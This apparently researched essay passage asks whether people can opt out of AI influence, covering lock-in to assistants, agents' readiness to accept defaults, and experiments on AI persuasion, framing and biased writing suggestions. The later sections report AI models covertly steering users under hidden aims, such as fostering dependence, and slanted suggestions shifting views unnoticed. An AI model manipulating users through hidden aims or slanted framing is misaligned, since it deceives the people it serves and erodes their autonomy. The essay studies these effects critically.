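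Attachment also grows with use, so leaving an assistant may be much harder after two years than in the first week. Suppose a new user would switch to a rival that was worth $10 more to her, but after two years of shared history she would switch only for a gain of $200. Her provider can now raise its price or let its service get worse by almost $200 before she leaves, even though the procedure for leaving hasn't changed. When she signed up, she could hardly have known how hard it would become to leave.

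Whether a user can stay with a model isn't entirely up to her. OpenAI said that it had built users' feedback about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to personality. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 was then retired from ChatGPT less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Even while GPT-4o was available, the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. The users who lost GPT-4o in August 2025 had a new default and no way to opt out of it within ChatGPT, whereas defenders of defaults usually assume that the alternatives will remain available.

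### Moving to another provider, or using none

Wu cites research suggesting that people become locked into a service when they can't take their data with them. OpenAI lets people on personal plans request a copy of their data and delete their accounts. Someone who moves to another provider can keep what she and ChatGPT wrote. But the new provider's model will answer her differently, so a copy of her data solves only part of the problem if she is attached to a particular model.

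How much of an AI companion survives a move to another service seems to depend partly on what the user thinks the companion is. Lai describes research by Banks on the closure of the companion app Soulmate. Some users tried to recreate their companion's personality on another service, while others believed that it had died with the app.

Some ChatGPT users don't have full control over leaving or opting out. People who use it through an employer's managed workspace have to ask the workspace owner to export their data or delete their accounts. On a personal account, a parent or guardian may decide whether a linked teenager can change the training setting.

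Giving up AI assistants altogether avoids most of these problems but means losing their help. That loss is small for someone who used one to plan holidays, but larger for a student whose course expects her to use one or an employee whose colleagues do their work through one. Other people can also still enter a non-user's words into an assistant. If a friend pastes her email into ChatGPT, the friend's settings determine whether OpenAI may train on it.

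### Letting an agent opt out

AI might also make other defaults easier to leave. An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, for instance by operating a web browser. It could look for optional charges, compare the alternatives, return the opt-out form and check the next bill. If a person has accounts with 50 companies and needs five minutes to find and change the settings at each, doing it herself would take more than four hours. With a reliable agent, she might spend five minutes explaining what she wants.

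This would strengthen the easy-exit claim considerably. An agent wouldn't miss a renewal date because it was busy, or procrastinate. With access to her accounts, it could tell the worker with the credit card debt that her pension contributions were costing her money. But this depends on the agent opting out of defaults that don't suit her, and experiments suggest that agents may accept them too readily.

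Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared eight language models with people in a game. Players chose between baskets of prizes and could use points to see what was in them. In half the rounds, the game offered one basket as a default. People chose that basket 51 per cent of the time when it wasn't the default and 88 per cent when it was. When offered the default, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it essentially every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 99 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 94 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at about 90 per cent, did not differ significantly from people.

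Most of the models accepted the default even in rounds where another basket was better, but they did so before paying to look and couldn't have known. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, and taking it was usually the right choice. Accepting it without thinking was very nearly the best strategy in this game. Several models earned about 180 points with the default on offer, compared with 175 for people and 184 for perfect play.

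In the same experiment, when the game suggested a basket at the start of a round, people took the suggestion 37 per cent of the time, and the models took it between 62 and 99 per cent. In rounds without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned about 171 points. In rounds with an early suggestion, people earned 172 and no model earned more than 159. The models remained sensitive to nudges even when asked to reason step by step. An agent that follows suggestions this readily would protect people poorly against a company that makes them for its own benefit.

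Newer models behave similarly when they operate a screen. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery, where each chose one of two products in six categories. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. On average, they would pick a given product half of the time without a default, but they kept it about 92 per cent of the time when the shop had already selected it.

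The researchers also ran the agents with a high reasoning setting, which makes a model work through a problem for longer before it acts. The share that kept the default fell to 86 per cent overall. In Gemini 3.5 Flash it fell from 84 to 48 per cent, so the default no longer had any visible effect, but the smaller models improved less. When the shop presented a product as the one with the highest customer satisfaction, however, agents chose it slightly more often with high reasoning (98 per cent) than without it (96 per cent). A company that wanted to keep its subscribers could write beside the cancellation button that most customers are happy they stayed.

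The effort of attending to a choice can't explain these results as it explains human inertia, because the agents had already opened the page and were choosing between two products in front of them. An easy opt-out therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. But the agents also had no reason to leave the default. Their instructions were to choose the products they preferred for a meal with friends, with no information about what the user liked, and keeping the tomatoes the shop had selected harmed nobody.

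A more relevant experiment would give an agent its user's preferences, set defaults that conflict with them, and count how often the agent opts out. An agent that missed one unwanted default in ten would still do better than most people, who leave far more of them in place. But it could do harm if its user assumed it had caught them all and stopped checking. The experiment should also vary who supplies the agent, because users might wonder whether an agent from OpenAI would turn off OpenAI's model-training setting as readily as a rival's.

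## Whether influence within an AI conversation can be exited

A user can switch off ChatGPT's memory or close the window and still keep an opinion that she formed while talking to it. Whether she can leave that opinion behind too depends on what makes a pension opt-out an exit. The opt-out has four features:

1. an identifiable default: the employee can find out that the company pays 3 per cent of her salary into a plan;
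2. a known alternative: she can take the money as pay;
3. a moment at which to leave: she can object before the next payday;
4. a result that leaving undoes: the deductions stop, though she may not get back what she has already paid in.

An employee may overlook all four, but a colleague could quickly point them out to her. When an AI assistant influences what someone thinks, some of the four may not exist.

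| Influence | Identifiable default | Known alternative | Moment to leave | Result that leaving undoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Yes, the recommended option | Only if the user or the assistant names one | Any time before she acts | Yes, until she acts |
| The framing of a summary | Rarely, since nothing marks the frame | Only if she reads the original or another summary | Before she relies on it, though nothing prompts her | Partly, since a first impression may remain |
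| Suggested text | Each phrase is visible, but the overall slant often isn't | Her own words | At every suggestion | The words, but not a change in her view |
| Persuasion over many turns | Yes if the aim is open, no if it is hidden | The opposite view, though perhaps not the best case for it | After any message | No, since a changed belief can outlast the chat |

### Recommendations and summaries

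Of the ways an AI can influence a user in conversation, a recommendation is the most like a default. If an assistant suggests a pension fund, the user can see which fund it is and can choose another before she invests. A recommendation is weaker than a default in one respect, because nothing happens if she ignores it, unless she has told an AI agent to act on its own advice.

People often resist recommendations when they already have an answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed 33 per cent of their answers when the system disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent when it agreed. The system was biased, but participants knew only that it had learned to do the task.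 They could, however, keep their own first answer. Someone who asks an assistant which fund to buy usually has no first answer to keep.

The framing of a summary is harder to opt out of. A summary of a medical report can give the chance of surviving an operation or the chance of dying, and the reader sees only the one it gives. She could compare the summary with the report, but she asked for a summary to avoid reading it.

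Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether framing affects people's choices in a chatbot conversation. The chatbot first asked people either simple yes-or-no questions, for instance about music, or a chain of comparisons that they had to keep in mind. It then gave them a choice in one of two wordings. When the choice was between a safe and a risky plan, the wording had an effect (Cohen's h) of 0.73 after the hard questions and 0.21 after the easy ones. If half of people pick a plan under one wording, about 83 per cent would pick it under the other after the hard questions, and about 60 per cent after the easy ones. A message about sustainability showed a similar pattern when people chose between a car and public transport. In both tasks, the effect after the easy questions was small enough to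 be chance. A third task, which gave distances in miles or minutes, showed no clear effect.

The framing tasks tested choices, not summaries, and only 548 people took part. But people often ask for a summary at the end of a long, complicated exchange, when framing may affect them most. In another 1,100 people, Pilli and Nallur found that describing an option as the person's current arrangement made it more popular in two of three tasks. An assistant can therefore create something very like an ordinary default just by how it describes the options.

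### Suggested text

Some writing assistants suggest the next few words as a person types. She can opt out of each suggestion almost effortlessly by continuing to type.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side, and could accept a suggestion by pressing a key. These participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves, and about one in four accepted no suggestions.

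People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as those who wrote unaided. In a later survey, 45 per cent of them said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. This assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the one that argued the other way shifted it by 0.19. These effects are small, but they came from a task that took about six minutes.

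Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University followed this up with two experiments in which over 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions.

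Declining a suggestion is therefore easy but comes too late, because the person has to read it first. She could turn the feature off, which would be a real exit, but she would first have to suspect that it was affecting her. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10 per cent of people who shared the assistant's view noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Both studies used assistants with a deliberate and strong bias, so an ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker effect on any one piece of writing, though people use ordinary assistants repeatedly.

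### Persuasion over many turns

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They instructed the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by almost 12 points relative to a control group.

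*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

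A person can leave a conversation after any message. In the 2025 experiments, people could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. They seem to have found the conversation interesting. Their staying, like staying in a pension plan, is weak evidence that they agreed to the result, since someone can enjoy a discussion without wanting it to change her vote.

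The political models at least argued openly for a position. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied advice with a hidden aim. 1,035 people in the US and the UK picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Depending on the condition, GPT-4o had no hidden aim, a beneficial one, or a harmful one, such as making the user more dependent on AI.

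People's ratings of a related belief moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average, counting moves in either direction. But the median change was near zero, so many of these moves cancelled out, and the 16 points don't measure the strength of the manipulation. A 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, which Shen and colleagues summarise, gives better evidence that hidden aims work. Participants moved towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions, and an AI with only a hidden aim was nearly as effective as one that also used explicit psychological tactics. A user who doesn't know the aim can't identify a default to opt out of.

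### Influence that adapts to the user

In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for digital influence that a system personalises and keeps adjusting as it gathers data about people. A default on a form stays the same until someone changes the form, so an employee who understands it can decide once, and a union official can show it to everybody else. When someone refuses a hypernudge, the system can use the refusal to choose its next attempt, so refusing one version doesn't end the influence.

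Koralus (2025) adds in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that personalisation makes influence harder for a community to challenge. People can argue about a warning label on a bottle of soda if everyone sees the same one, but if each person sees something different, nobody knows what the others saw. This weakens the protection that journalists and unions give to people who don't read their payslips.

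So far, the evidence supports the worry about adaptation better than the worry about personal data. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the user's attitudes, and in some versions her age and politics, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. But a conversation also contains more material than a short message, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

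A further test came closer to what Yeung describes. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, but it added less than a point on average for the leading commercial models. A company with years of conversations to learn from might do better. It might also change people's opinions without aiming to, if it selected replies that kept them talking.

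### What remains afterwards

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from one of the 2025 experiments again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, which found that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Neither Shen's group nor Jakesch's measured how long their effects lasted, though Jakesch's group thought theirs were probably transient.

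A pension default keeps its full effect until somebody acts, whereas most of the political effect of the AI conversations had disappeared within a month without anyone doing anything. This difference partly favours AI, but the user can't choose to get rid of the remaining effect the way an employee can opt out of the pension by sending an email. Decisions she made before her opinion drifted back, such as voting or giving money the day after the conversation, may also be permanent.

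Regular use could also renew the effect before it fades. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points in the same direction, and 40 per cent of the total shift remains a month later. She is 10 points from where she started after the first conversation, 14 after the second, and eventually almost 17. By then, she is still nearly 7 points away just before each new conversation. These figures may be too high, because later conversations would probably move her less than the first, but the effect of a daily habit can't be measured with one conversation and one follow-up.

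### Whether warnings help

General warnings seem to do little. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, and Science News reports that people remained strikingly susceptible to influence. Koralus compares a notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" to the cookie banners on European websites, which give people practically no control.

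A warning reduces an AI's persuasiveness more when it gives people a reason for suspicion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with GPT-4.1. The strongest warning said that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party, and showed a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, with the strongest one. A vaguer notice about bias that AI companies try to correct reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did.

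So most of the persuasive effect remained even after a pointed warning. The researchers had also told GPT-4.1 to be truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold. If those economists are right, the warning helped people keep mistaken views. It made them more resistant to persuasion, but apparently no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

Companies might instead warn users only during conversations that look manipulative. Shen and colleagues tested this idea indirectly by running existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion on their transcripts. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relation to how much people's beliefs changed, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak one. Warnings based on these methods would often appear in conversations that didn't change people's beliefs, and would not appear in some that did.

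### When there is no earlier view to return to

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her elderly mother should move in with her. She has never thought about it and has mixed feelings. After half an hour of questions and advice, she concludes that family should look after family and invites her mother to move in. If the assistant had started with her marriage and her job, she might have concluded that her mother would be happier in a place of her own.

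Saghai's test asks whether someone who doesn't want what an influence promotes could easily oppose it. The test hardly applies to a woman who had no preference before she talked to an AI assistant. She also has no earlier position to return to. An employee who leaves a pension plan gets her full pay again, but if this woman rejected everything the assistant had said, she would only be undecided.

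Koralus, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, holds that people partly discover their values by making decisions. If so, an assistant that influences a user's choice also affects how she judges her options. She may later use the same standard to judge the assistant's advice. Her satisfaction would then be weak evidence that the advice was good. The same is true of a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way someone nudges him.

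Writing can have a similar effect. Jakesch and colleagues mention self-perception theory, the idea that people without firm attitudes may infer what they think from what they do. Someone who has just written three sentences praising social media may conclude that she likes it, even if an assistant supplied one of them.

A user may not remember having been undecided. At the end of their study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought before it began. The assistants had shifted these answers too, by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation. The effect was small, and the researchers mention it only as a flaw in their measure, but it suggests that people can lose track of the view they would return to if they opted out.

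The woman was not wrong to seek advice. People have always formed their views with the help of parents, friends and books, and they cannot opt out of their upbringing. If she had asked her sister instead, the order of the questions would have mattered just as much. But she knows her sister and can allow for her opinions, and other people would ask someone else. Millions of people may consult the same model, so a slight bias in how it approaches such questions could push many families the same way.

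### Whether good reasons need an exit

Defenders of AI advice can reply that a person persuaded by good reasons doesn't need an exit. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a painkiller she plans to take is dangerous with her blood pressure medicine. She checks the leaflet, finds the same warning and changes her mind. She doesn't need a way to restore her earlier belief, because she accepts the new one on the evidence and can give it up if better evidence comes along. Saghai also counts rational persuasion as fully non-controlling, so it doesn't have to be easy to resist. On this view, an effect that lasts a month is what one would expect if people had learned something.

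The experiments partly support this reply. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies in 2025. The most effective was telling the AI to provide facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the simple instruction. If AI persuades mainly by giving people information, its influence is more like a teacher's than like that of a subliminal message.

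However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When instructed to use evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. At two minutes per claim, a user would need more than 50 minutes to check them all, while the average conversation took nine. She may be responding to what look like reasons without being able to tell which are true.

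Speed seems to matter a great deal. In the 2026 experiments, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Perhaps people who hear more evidence are more justified in changing their minds, or perhaps they receive claims faster than they can assess them. Researchers could find out which by letting some people check the claims afterwards and seeing whether they kept their new opinions.

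True claims can also mislead when someone selects which ones a person hears. Suppose a person thinks a policy is as likely to be good as bad, and there are four equally strong arguments on each side, each of which should change the odds by a factor of 1.5. If she hears all eight, she should stay at 50 per cent. If she hears only the four in favour, the odds become about 5 to 1 (1.5 to the power of four), and she will be 84 per cent confident that the policy is good. She responded reasonably to each argument, but whoever instructed the model determined her conclusion. She could correct for this if she knew that the model would argue only one side.

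An assistant that gives true and fairly chosen reasons needs no exit, and its influence is easier to defend than that of most defaults. But the user usually can't tell from the conversation whether her assistant gives such reasons. The defence also doesn't apply very well to writing assistants. Jakesch and colleagues found that the difference in participants' writing appeared from the first sentence, whereas convincing arguments would probably have changed their writing gradually.

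### When users push back

Another advantage of a conversation over a form is that the user can answer back. She can ask why the assistant recommends a fund, refuse to discuss something, ask for the strongest case on the other side, or put the same question to a different system. Telephone consultations helped some employees at the Afghan phone company change their savings rate, and an assistant can offer something similar at any hour, as often as someone likes. For a person who uses it this way, a conversation may offer more freedom than any opt-out form.

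But users seem to push back mainly when something makes them suspicious. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, rather than disengaging. In the writing study, people who disagreed with the assistant were more likely to notice its slant and accepted fewer of its suggestions. Knowledge probably helps too, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

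Nothing prompts a user to ask for opposing arguments if she has no opinion, knows little about the subject and has no reason to distrust the assistant. The woman with the elderly mother could have asked for the case against living together at any point, and a good assistant would have given it. She didn't ask because the conversation seemed to be going well.

Experiments may underestimate how much people resist influence, because participants discuss a topic someone else chose and then answer the survey immediately. In ordinary life, the woman could sleep on the decision and ring her sister. A useful study would measure how often people ask an assistant for the opposing case before acting on its advice, and whether they do so more often when the decision is important.

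### Substitutes for an exit

An assistant could show the alternatives before it recommends anything, which would give the user the second feature of an exit. But the assistant would still decide which alternatives to list and in what order, and a user who is shown three pension funds may not think of a fourth.

It may be better for the user to write down her own view first. Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This doesn't prevent influence, since the people who judged faces had also answered first and still changed a third of their answers when the AI disagreed. But they knew they were changing them, and a written note gives the user a record that doesn't depend on her memory. The woman with the elderly mother could at least write that she was undecided and list what worried her.

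Koralus proposes a "philosophic turn", in which AI systems help people mainly by asking questions instead of steering them. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student faces the main questions in a subject but doesn't try to win her over. The student may never find out what the tutor thinks. On Koralus's account, a changed view is still a person's own if the question that changed it helps her reach a judgement that would survive other relevant questions, whether she thought of the question herself or an AI system asked it. He contrasts this with a food delivery app that shows a hungry customer what is most popular in her area. She may order it for fear of missing out, though she wouldn't stand by that reason if she stopped to think.

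The proposal suits the hardest case better than an opt-out does, because it doesn't require an earlier preference. But questions can steer people too. "How would you feel if your mother were unhappy in a home?" and "What would you have to give up?" are both fair, but an assistant that asks only one of them favours one side of the decision. Koralus therefore requires that the system aim at the truth and that users keep control of it, though a user can't easily check whether the system is aiming at the truth.

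He also accepts that tutor and student may reach different conclusions that both survive questioning. If the woman could have settled on either answer about her mother, the questions may have determined which one she reached. She would still understand the decision better than if the assistant had told her what to do. The method takes time, however, and someone buying a kettle probably just wants a recommendation.

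Editable memory lets a user stop an assistant from using stored details about her in later advice, but deleting them doesn't change what she has come to believe. Since personal information added less than half a point to persuasion in the 2025 experiments, deleting it may not make her much harder to persuade either. Memory might be more useful if the assistant, with her permission, saved what she thought before a conversation and showed it to her a month later, along with the reasons she gave for changing her mind.

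A second opinion helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose an assistant gives a slanted answer to one question in ten. If another assistant is slanted equally often but independently, both will be slanted on only one question in a hundred. If the second shares nine tenths of the first one's slants, both will be slanted on nine in a hundred, and the user gains almost nothing. Koralus notes that models may be highly correlated because developers train them on the same data. A second assistant that agrees may also be falsely reassuring, since the people who judged faces almost never reconsidered an answer that matched the AI's. A friend who knows the user well may be a better choice than another assistant, especially if the user asks for the friend's opinion before sharing the first assistant's answer.
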